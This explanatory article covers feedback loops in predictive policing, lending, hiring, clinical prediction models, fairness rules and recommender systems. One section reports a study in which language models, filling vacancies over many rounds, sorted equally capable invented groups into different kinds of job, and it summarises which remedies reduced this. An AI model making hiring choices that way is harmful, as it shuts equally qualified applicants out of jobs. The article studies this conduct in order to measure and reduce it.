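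The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of map had no effect, so neither result is evidence of an effect. Total arrests in the divisions were about the same on both kinds of day, though slightly lower on algorithm days in one division. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, because arrests per recorded crime did not rise. That rate fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and barely changed in the other two.

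This is fairly good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not noticeably change who got arrested that day. It is much weaker evidence about a feedback loop. Both kinds of day took place in the same divisions, so if patrols were gradually distorting the crime records, the distortion could affect both the analyst's maps and the algorithm's, and comparing the days would not reveal it. The comparison would also miss any other bias that both methods shared. The ratio of arrests to crimes has a similar weakness, because it could stay the same if extra patrols both recorded more crimes and made more arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches, and that the results might not hold for software trained on arrests or on offences that police have discretion over.

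Jabri measured how patrols affect crime records in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. Until 20 November 2019, the police department's daytime PredPol maps used assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, burglaries from cars and reports of gunfire. The department then added home and business burglaries, which changed the boxes on the map. PredPol happened to keep calculating the old boxes in the background without sending them to anyone. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers had received with boxes that the same method had chosen but officers never saw, adjusting for each box's recent crime.

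Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, from an average of 9.3. The total for each box and its eight neighbours also fell, so crime did not move next door. But calls about gunfire roughly doubled, rising by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, by 0.8 per 1,000, but the evidence was weaker.

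Whether the loop is damping or reinforcing therefore depends on the type of crime. Where patrols deter burglary or robbery, police record fewer of these crimes and the next forecast is lower, so the loop is damping. Gunfire calls, which also went into the forecasts, rise with patrols, so their loop is reinforcing. Traffic incidents would also produce a reinforcing loop, but this jurisdiction did not use them as an input. Jabri stresses that feedback could amplify existing inequalities. But for the crimes the software used, the fall in burglary and robbery records was several times larger than the rise in gunfire calls, so the overall loop was probably damping. A department that added minor offences to its inputs could reverse that.

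Racial disparities in arrests still widened. In and around the targeted boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall proportionally (p = 0.019 for the difference). There was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose. PredPol uses crime records, not the race of the people arrested, so this disparity could arise without a feedback loop. It came from what officers did where the map directed them, which makes it a product of deployment. Jabri had no data on officers' movements, so the estimates measure the effect of putting a box on the map, whether or not officers went there.

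In Jabri's data, the forecasts also returned repeatedly to a small share of places. Over about nine months, 1,924 boxes appeared at least once on the original type of daytime map. Nearly half appeared on fewer than six days, but about 6% appeared on more than 100. Persistent crime could explain those frequent appearances as easily as a feedback loop could.

The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts sent to dozens of US police agencies. It found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it did not. These were real forecasts, unlike Lum and Isaac's, but again, comparing neighbourhoods can't show whether the differences came from actual crime, uneven reporting or feedback.

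### Prediction compared with hot-spot policing

Police sent patrols to high-crime areas long before they had PredPol. In *hot-spot policing*, analysts map recent crimes and send officers to the densest clusters. This practice also has a feedback loop, so a city deciding whether to buy forecasting software needs to know which method's loop is worse.

Semsar and colleagues simulated PredPol and two versions of hot-spot mapping in Baltimore, using the city's actual crime records. One version of hot-spot mapping used the past month's crimes and the other used about a year's. For 300 days from 1 January 2019, each method assigned officers to neighbourhoods, the officers detected some of that day's crimes, and those crimes went into the data for the next day. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes on average. The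 researchers ran each method in eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and either no reports from residents or reports of 40% of crimes.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime in six settings, and it spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six. But that evenness declined over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. In most settings, the decline was fastest under PredPol. By the last day, the longer map was detecting the most crime in six settings. PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear in a longer run. Semsar and colleagues stopped at 300 days because crime patterns change over longer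 periods, which makes the effect of feedback hard to isolate.

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. The racial gap narrowed for a while in some settings, but only where patrols started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and shifted towards the other's. If the shift had continued past equality, the gap would have reopened in the other direction.

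Semsar and colleagues list their study's main weaknesses in the preprint. They treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so any bias in them was counted as a real difference in crime. They also used the same reporting rate everywhere, which rules out the kind of error in the Bogotá simulation. Their simulated patrols detect crimes but never prevent any. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, prevention affected the records more than detection did, so the Baltimore simulation probably overstates how quickly a runaway feedback loop would develop in forecasts of burglary or robbery.

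## Why do early mistakes about a group persist in lending and hiring?

Residents can report crimes in places the police neglect, but nobody reports whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Employers have the same problem, known as selective labels, because they see job performance only among the people they hire. Selective labels make some mistakes much harder to discover than others. If a lender overestimates how likely a group is to repay, it will lend to them and see the defaults in its records. But if it underestimates them and stops lending, it collects no new records that could prove the estimate wrong.

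### Ten trial loans

Suppose a lender breaks even if borrowers repay 75% of its loans. It has no experience of two groups, both of which repay 80% of the time. It makes ten loans to each group and continues lending to a group only if borrowers repay at least 75% of them, which means eight or more. For each group, there is a 32% chance that borrowers repay seven or fewer and the lender stops lending to that group. It then never makes the further loans that would have revealed its mistake. There is also a 44% chance that the lender accepts one group and rejects the other, even though they are equally creditworthy.

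A third group repays only 70% of the time, so the lender should turn it down. It has a 38% chance of passing the trial, but if it passes, the lender keeps lending to it and learns from the results. The group has less than a 2% chance of repaying 75% or more of its next 400 loans.

Across many lenders, the first two groups would repay 80% of the trial loans, so the trial results are accurate on average. The error comes from the decision to stop lending. Lenders that stop keep an average repayment record of 65% for the group, while the records of lenders that continue approach 80%. The final estimate averages about 75% across all lenders, five points too low. This is endogenous bias in the statistical sense, and it results from applying one reasonable rule to everyone.

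Checking again later increases the risk of wrongly rejecting a good group if a check can only lead the lender to stop lending. If the lender reviews the groups that passed the first check after 20 loans and requires 15 repayments, the risk rises from 32% to 37%. A longer trial before the first decision reduces it, to 16% with 40 loans and 9% with 100. Small groups are therefore at a disadvantage when the lender makes trial loans in proportion to applications. If it makes 100 to a majority and ten to a minority, for example, it is more than three times as likely to reject the minority by mistake.

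Real lenders rarely judge a group by a simple tally. Their models combine many features, so repayments by one group can improve predictions for similar people in another. This makes early mistakes easier to correct, but they can still persist in a fitted model. In an example from Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender rejected 90% of applicants indefinitely.

### How sensible choices produce false stereotypes

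The lender has to balance *exploration*, choosing some options that look worse now in order to learn about them, against *exploitation*, choosing whatever has worked best so far. Mathematicians study this problem with the *multi-armed bandit*, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull gives information only about that machine. A gambler who explores too little may settle on a machine because of one lucky win, while exploring too much wastes money on bad machines.

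In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue that people can form false stereotypes simply by choosing among groups to get the most benefit in the long run. This was enough to produce such stereotypes in their bandit models and in two online experiments with 2,404 people, whereas psychologists have usually explained them by people's motives, the limits of their thinking or a lack of information. If an early encounter with one group goes well, people have little reason to try the others, even if those groups are equally good or better. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) extended this work to a hiring game, whose players came to believe that some invented groups were more competent or more trustworthy than others.

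### The hiring game with language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of an imaginary city and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. The jobs fall into four classes, depending on whether people associate them with competence and with warmth. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers on competence only, childcare aides on warmth only, and janitors on neither. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the model knows only which group each applicant belongs to. It picks one, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the instructions don't mention this.

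Any way of choosing therefore earns 36 points on average. A player who gives every doctor's job to a Tufa loses nothing on average, and has no incentive to find out that a Weki would do just as well. If a player stays with a group after a success and switches after a failure, there is a 39% chance that all ten vacancies in a given class of job go to whichever group the player happened to try first.

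Wu and colleagues measure the result with a *stratification index*. It starts from the *entropy* of each group's hires, a measure of how evenly they spread across the four classes. If pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that fall in class j, then

**index = 2 − the average over groups of (−Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ)**

The entropy is 2 for a group with equal numbers in all four classes and 0 for a group with every hire in one class, so the index runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting). The table shows the index if every group gets ten hires split in the same proportions, though the main class may differ between groups.

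| Split of each group's ten hires | Index |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.03 |
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Random assignment scored 0.25, because ten hires rarely spread evenly by chance. The human players scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, between the fourth and fifth rows, with 30 runs for each model and prompt style. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 when it answered without writing out its reasoning first. The lowest of the leading models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B, scored 0.89 with written reasoning, about the same as people. Five models also sorted people strongly by ethnic group when assigning refugees to Canadian cities (1.13 on average) and by fictional clan when assigning conscripts to army camps (1.26).

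The index measures sorting between kinds of job, so it can miss outright exclusion. If a model hired a Tufa for all 40 jobs, group and kind of job would be unrelated, and the index would be zero.

### Did the models learn the bias during the game?

Different runs generally produced different stereotypes about the invented groups. If the models had brought the bias with them, for instance because "Tufa" resembled words that their training data linked with doctors, the same group should have got the same jobs in every run. Wu and colleagues compared each group's spread of jobs between runs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and the jobs with ones that people associate with each, two models sorted applicants about as strongly as before.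 But the differences between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, which suggests that these models were mostly repeating stereotypes they already had.

Some models probably started with leanings, although Wu and colleagues concluded that they had no prior associations. The researchers tested this by offering five models single vacancies with no earlier hires to learn from, 400 times for each model and style of prompt. The index came out between 0.03 and 0.23, which they judged to be low because it was below 0.25. But 0.25 is the score for random choices over 40 hires. Over 400, chance differences even out, and random choices would score only about 0.02. The clearest case of a prior leaning is Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning, which had the highest score on this check and the smallest difference between runs in the main game (0.30). For most of the other models, the large differences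 between runs are still good evidence that they formed their stereotypes during the game.

### Why more capable models did worse

Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors in every family that Wu and colleagues compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for social stereotypes, tended to do worse in the game. BBQ tests single answers, so it can't detect a bias that forms over a series of decisions.

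Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results. If a Reku fails as a doctor, a weak model may ignore the failure and choose almost at random next time, while a stronger one treats it as evidence. Tech Brew quoted one of the researchers as saying that generalising from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for". This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. A low index could also have another cause, since a weak model that always picked the first name on the list would score zero too.

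The newest models in the study, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from the first half of 2025. By July 2026, when ICML included the study in its session *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability*, AI companies had released considerably stronger models. The trend within each model family suggests that these newer models might stratify even more. But a model good enough to notice that the groups don't differ might stratify less, so the game would have to be repeated with current models to find out.

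### Which remedies worked

Asking a model to write out its reasoning usually reduced the index, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. The fourth, Qwen, still scored 0.91.

Lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10% worked better, because frequent failures led the models to try other groups. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with written reasoning, but still 1.23 without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in this version. When Wu and colleagues then gave it more realistic odds, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its index rose again, to 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it.

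More information about the applicants also helped. In the refugee version, adding age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42, even though neither should matter to where someone settles. Perhaps any extra detail lets a model attribute the results to something other than ethnicity. But the index only measures sorting by ethnic group, so it would not show whether a model had started sorting people by age instead.

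Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had mixed results. The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the mayor awarded an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. A player who fills all ten vacancies in a class from one group earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 points, while a player who rotates among the groups earns about 6.7. Over the four classes, rotating earns an extra 15 points, compared with 36 from successful hires. With this bonus, almost all the models spread jobs more evenly than random assignment would, although Google's Gemini remained biased.

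The bonus worked by rewarding variety and did not make the models better at judging the groups. Wu and colleagues found that it could reduce the number of successful hires when groups really did suit different jobs. An employer would therefore have to know whether the groups differ before deciding whether to use it, which is what exploration was supposed to find out. Real employers can also explore deliberately, at some cost.

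In another version without the bonus, each group had a 90% chance of success in one class of job and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, 40 hires provide little evidence. Someone who rotated evenly through the groups would see each one only two or three times in each class, and would be right about a third of the time by naming the group with the best record. With 80 hires, the same method would be right about 39% of the time, but the models stayed at 26%, so they made little use of the extra evidence.

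### When people can overrule the model

*Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions such as loan approvals and found that continually updating a discriminatory model with new outcomes could help it correct itself. But people with the authority to override the model's predictions could obstruct that correction, and could even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory over time.

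The trial-loan arithmetic shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model approves 40 applicants from each of two groups, all with an 80% chance of repaying, but loan officers distrust the second group and overrule 30 of its approvals. At the next review, the first group has a 16% chance of falling below the 75% repayment requirement by bad luck. The second group has only ten loans on record, so its chance is 32%. If it falls short, the record will seem to confirm the officers' doubts, even though it includes none of the people they turned down.

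Overruling can also have the opposite effect, because an officer who approves someone the model would have rejected produces outcome data that would not exist if the model had decided alone. Bauer and colleagues note that their results matter for planned rules that would require people to be involved in such decisions. Such rules could help or harm, depending on which of the model's decisions people tend to reverse.

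### From invented groups to real applicants

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies already use AI in recruitment. But the hiring game leaves out most of what an employer would know, such as an applicant's qualifications and work history. The refugee experiments suggest that relevant details like these weaken the bias, though Claude and Gemini still scored around 0.7 with extra details. Most real employers also wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, and the answer is rarely a simple yes or no.

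The model in the game can form a stereotype partly because it has access to all its earlier hires and their results. A tool that assesses each application with no record of previous ones could not form one in this way unless someone retrained it on the outcomes. The game is closer to an AI agent that handles recruitment over a long period and keeps notes on what has worked. Wu and colleagues tested two models in a simple agent set-up, where the models made each hire by calling a software tool, and both still stratified strongly (1.11 and 1.42).

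Real groups come with existing stereotypes, so a model's first few choices would be less arbitrary than in the game, which could make things worse. If a model initially prefers one group for a job and most people it hires do well, the good results will seem to justify the preference, and other groups will get few chances to show that they would have done equally well. The inherited bias would then determine who gets hired first, and selective labels would make it hard to correct. Wu and colleagues' version with real group names fits this account, but the models started with strong preferences, so it can't show how much bias the feedback added.

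Field data don't settle this question either. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants were for positions where the screening disadvantaged their group enough to count as "adverse impact" under US employment law. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. Old hiring records or a poor choice of what to measure could have produced these gaps without any feedback.

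An early mistake is less likely to shut a group out everywhere if each firm's system learns separately. Five lenders that each ran their own ten-loan trial would all wrongly reject the same group only about 0.3% of the time, but the chance would be 32% if they all relied on one trial. If employers' systems do form stereotypes from their own early hires, the differences between runs in the hiring game suggest that separate systems would often favour different groups. An applicant rejected by one firm might then do better at another that used a different system.

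## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

Selective labels are less of a problem in hospitals, which usually record what happened to every patient. But staff have often acted on the model's prediction before they record the outcome, so the record partly reflects the treatment. A prediction is *self-defeating* if the response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and *self-fulfilling* if the response makes it more likely. Self-defeating predictions correspond to a negative feedback strength (β) in Hardt's formula.

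### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Suppose a certain type of patient has a 40% risk of kidney failure, and a model trained on old records predicts this correctly. The hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and treatment halves these patients' risk to 20%. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records without including data on who got treatment. The retrained model predicts a 20% risk for these patients, which is below the cut-off, so the hospital stops treating them. Their risk returns to 40%, and treatment resumes only after the hospital retrains the model again.

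Of every 1,000 such patients, 200 suffer kidney failure in one period and 400 in the next, an average of 300. If the hospital had kept the original model, the number would have stayed at 200. Training on all the records, old and new, doesn't help, because the overall average stays close to the 30% cut-off and the alarm is still off about half the time. The retrained model correctly estimates a 20% risk with treatment, but the hospital needs to know the risk without treatment.

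Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), simulated this process with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. In one scenario, a model predicted which patients would die, some of the patients it correctly flagged were saved as a result, and the hospital retrained the model on the altered records. The researchers always set the alarm to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alarm.

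In the 2022 preprint of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, specificity dropped from 44% to 27% even when only 5% of correct alarms prevented a death. The few patients saved don't obviously explain a drop this large. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died, the model would have caught 90 of them, and 5% of those is four or five people.

Another assumption in the simulation may matter more. Staff also neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, and those patients died. This added only about four deaths per 1,000 patients, but those who died had looked healthy on admission, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must raise alarms for many other healthy-looking patients. The averages over all the retrainings fit this explanation. Specificity was 60% when the model had no influence, 48% when 5% of correct alarms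 prevented a death, and 41% when half did.

One model can also cause this problem for another. Kidney injury often precedes death, so a model that helps prevent kidney injury also changes the records that a later mortality model learns from. In the simulation, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity as a result. When a hospital used both models at once, acting on one model's prediction could make the other model's prediction out of date, which reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

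Vaid and colleagues tried either giving the model data on which patients had received an intervention or removing those patients from the data, but neither fully restored performance. The published paper notes that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how well the advice will work, so the simulation can't predict the size of the effect in a particular hospital. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking which patients a prediction has affected.

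### When a mistake enters the records

If clinicians record a model's wrong prediction as a diagnosis, the medical record can make the prediction look correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated clinicians who always accepted an imperfect model's answer. The *false positive rate*, the share of healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags, grew uncontrollably as the researchers updated the model. This did not happen without the feedback loop.

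Errors can accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses 10% of 900 healthy patients as ill, and clinicians record every diagnosis. The next model is trained on records that list those 90 people as ill. If it diagnoses similar patients in the same way, and also wrongly diagnoses 10% of the remaining 810, its actual false positive rate is 19%. After another round it is 27%. Comparing the predictions with the records would not reveal the earlier mistakes, because the records contain the same mistakes.

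Adam and colleagues also varied how much clinicians trusted the model, which affected how far the false positive rate rose, and they proposed rules for discarding cases that probably had wrong labels. Total trust is an extreme assumption, since a later test or the patient's recovery will often contradict a wrong diagnosis. Under that assumption, false alarms add illnesses that never existed to the records. This pushes the error in the opposite direction from the first scenario in Vaid and colleagues' study, where correct alarms reduced the number of deaths in the records and the retrained model tended to underestimate risk.

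### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Self-fulfilling predictions can also change a patient's outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Doctors similarly use some prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid giving burdensome treatment to people it seems unlikely to help.

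van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse a hypothetical cancer clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, so the clinic decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis and lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

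Suppose the clinic has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The model correctly predicts 60% and 40% from the old records. The clinic now treats only patients with a prediction above 50%, so the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80.

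The model's *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy, nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups' outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The prediction of 40% for the fast group is now wrong, as a careful check would reveal. But if the clinic retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20%, which matches that data exactly, and the clinic will still deny radiotherapy to the people who would benefit.

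van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each of four situations.

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

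The radiotherapy clinic is in the last row and the kidney alarm is in the first. In the first row, successful treatment makes high-risk patients more like everyone else, so the model has more difficulty distinguishing them. If a hospital withdrew the kidney alarm because its AUC had fallen, it would be removing an effective tool.

*Calibration*, which means that outcomes occur as often as the model predicts, has a similar limitation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated in use, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either each type of patient gets the same treatment as before, or treatment has changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. A model that improves or worsens outcomes will therefore lose its calibration.

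These results assume that the model divides patients into only two types, that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, that it now follows the cut-off strictly, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet all of these conditions, so the table is more a guide to interpretation than a test. It is still relevant to tools already in use, such as a sepsis model that many hospitals had adopted when Wong and colleagues evaluated it in 2021. van Amsterdam and colleagues note that low accuracy in such an evaluation could mean either that the model is poor or that staff successfully treated the patients it flagged. To find out which is true, they recommend randomly giving some care teams access to the model and comparing patients' outcomes.

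### Fair lending rules and later credit scores

Getting a loan can also change a borrower's credit score, since repaying raises it and defaulting lowers it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examined whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group would improve its scores. It compared a bank that only maximises profit with banks that follow one of two fairness rules. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates for both groups. *Equal opportunity* requires that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in both groups.

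In the simulation, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher chance to profit. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it breaks even at 80%. The following example uses an invented group of 100 people to show what happens when the bank lends more freely. Profit is measured in units of what the bank earns on a repaid loan.

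| Chance of repayment | People | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 50 | −60 | −2 |

A bank that only maximises profit lends to the first 30 people, which raises the average score of the whole group by 15.8 points. Lending to the first 50 would raise it by 17.3 points. Lending to the first 80 would lower it by 0.8 points, because the last 30 borrowers would lose more points in total than the other borrowers would gain.

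Demographic parity can push the bank that far. Suppose that 80% of the majority have a 90% chance of repaying, the rest are poor risks, and the minority makes up 18% of applicants. If the bank raises both approval rates by one percentage point, anywhere up to 80%, then for every 100 applicants it earns at least 0.41 units from the majority and loses at most 0.36 from the minority. It therefore makes more money by lending too much to the minority than by turning away good customers in the majority.

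Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and had about the same effect on their scores as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, neither rule lowered the average, probably because a bank that cautious approves fewer people in both groups.

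The scores were real, but the gains and penalties were assumptions, and the result can depend on them. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, approving 80 people in the example would raise the average by 19.5 points, compared with 18 under profit maximisation. The study also covers only one round of lending, and assumes that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged and that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying. The model therefore leaves out the information a bank would gain by lending to a group it had wrongly judged unlikely to repay. However, Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. They also suggest that the bank could directly maximise the group's expected score gain while limiting its own loss of profit.

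### When people change their behaviour

People can also change how they act in anticipation of a decision, which affects a conflict between two measures of fairness. *Error-rate balance* means that people who behave the same way have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. *Predictive parity* means that a favourable decision is equally reliable for each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) showed that an imperfect system generally can't satisfy both if the groups behave differently.

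Suppose a tax office accepts 80% of honest returns and 20% of dishonest ones without an audit in each of two groups, so the error rates are equal. If 50% of the first group's returns and 16% of the second's are honest, 80% of the accepted returns from the first group are honest, compared with 43% from the second.

The proof of this conflict takes the 50% and 16% as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them depend on the system. In their model, each person has a private cost of complying, which is negative for those who would comply anyway. The *stakes* are what a favourable decision is worth, such as the expense of an audit avoided. Honesty raises the chance of acceptance from 20% to 80%, so a person complies if

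**cost of complying ≤ stakes × (0.8 − 0.2)**

In one of their examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If the stakes are 1.67 for everyone, 84% of the first group and 50% of the second comply. Changing the stakes equally for everyone changes both percentages but never makes them equal, because complying is generally harder for the second group. But if the tax office doubles the stakes for the second group to 3.33, 84% of each group complies and the system meets both fairness measures. An audit then has to cost people in the second group twice as much.

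Whether unequal stakes are necessary depends on how the groups' costs differ. If the first group's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, stakes of 3.33 for everyone bring compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third example, the second group's costs are centred on −1 instead, so 84% of that group and 50% of the first comply without any stakes. The only equal stakes that close this gap are negative, which punishes honesty and lowers compliance to 16% in both groups.

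Penn and Patty offer this as a proof of what is possible, not as a policy recommendation. They note that governments already vary consequences in some areas, for instance by scaling fines to income. They assume that people know how the system works, want a favourable decision whether or not they deserve it, and can choose the behaviour the system is meant to detect. The last assumption is reasonable for paying taxes or following regulations, but not for medical diagnoses or past crimes, which no incentive can change. The tax office would also have to know how strongly each group responds to the stakes. If it misjudged this, one group could face harsher consequences without the two fairness measures being met.

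## How do recommendations and their users change each other?

Most people affect a recommender system, the software that picks which videos, songs or products an app shows, without trying to. They can click only on what they see, so the app gets no data on the items it left out. If it treats the missing clicks as a lack of interest, the result is *exposure bias*. A lender can tell that it has no repayment record for someone it rejected, but a recommender that learns from clicks alone may not distinguish a song that users never saw from one they saw and didn't like.

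Suppose an app ranks two equally good songs by their past clicks. Everyone who opens the app notices the top song, but only half of them notice the second, and people click on a song they notice 10% of the time. The top song therefore gets two-thirds of the clicks. If song A starts one click ahead, song B has only a 50% chance of ever catching up. If B does catch up, the two songs again have equal chances, so A's overall chance of ending up permanently ahead is 75%. If A leads by five clicks, B's chance of catching up is 3%. In the long run, the song that stays ahead gets twice as many clicks as the other, even though they are equally good. Dividing each song's clicks by its views would show that they are equal, but if the app shows only the top song, B has no views and its click rate can't be calculated.

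The musicians lose out too. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) counts such rich-get-richer effects as a fairness problem, because a system should not unduly favour creators who are already popular and perhaps well funded. Testing may not reveal the problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) points out that only recommended items get feedback, and that this feedback can end up in the test data as well as the training data.

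### Three ways for a feed to narrow

If someone's feed becomes less varied over a year, the system's estimate of their tastes may have narrowed while the tastes stayed the same (the model loop in the lender's table), or the tastes may have changed (the individual loop). If the whole platform becomes less varied, the people it served badly may have left (the sampling loop). More complete data would correct a wrong estimate, but if someone's tastes have changed, the estimate is already right.

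In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) isolated the first effect by simulating 100 people whose tastes never changed. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew exactly what everyone liked. When a recommender trained only once, people with similar profiles made slightly more similar choices than they would have under the ideal one, but the difference soon faded. When it retrained every round, their choices kept growing more alike, without a matching gain in how much they liked them. The people who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become most like their nearest neighbour.

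*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies how people's interests change as they use a recommender system. In its simulation, clicking on an item changes a person's interest in it by a small step, and seeing it without clicking changes their interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. For about half the items, a click raises interest. The more interested someone is, the more likely they are to click, so interest in these items can reinforce itself. Suppose clicks raise interest in both football and cookery videos, each step is 0.01 on the paper's scale, and someone starts with a 73% chance of clicking on football videos and a 27% chance of clicking on cookery videos. After they have seen 100 of each, the chances are typically about 83% and 17%.

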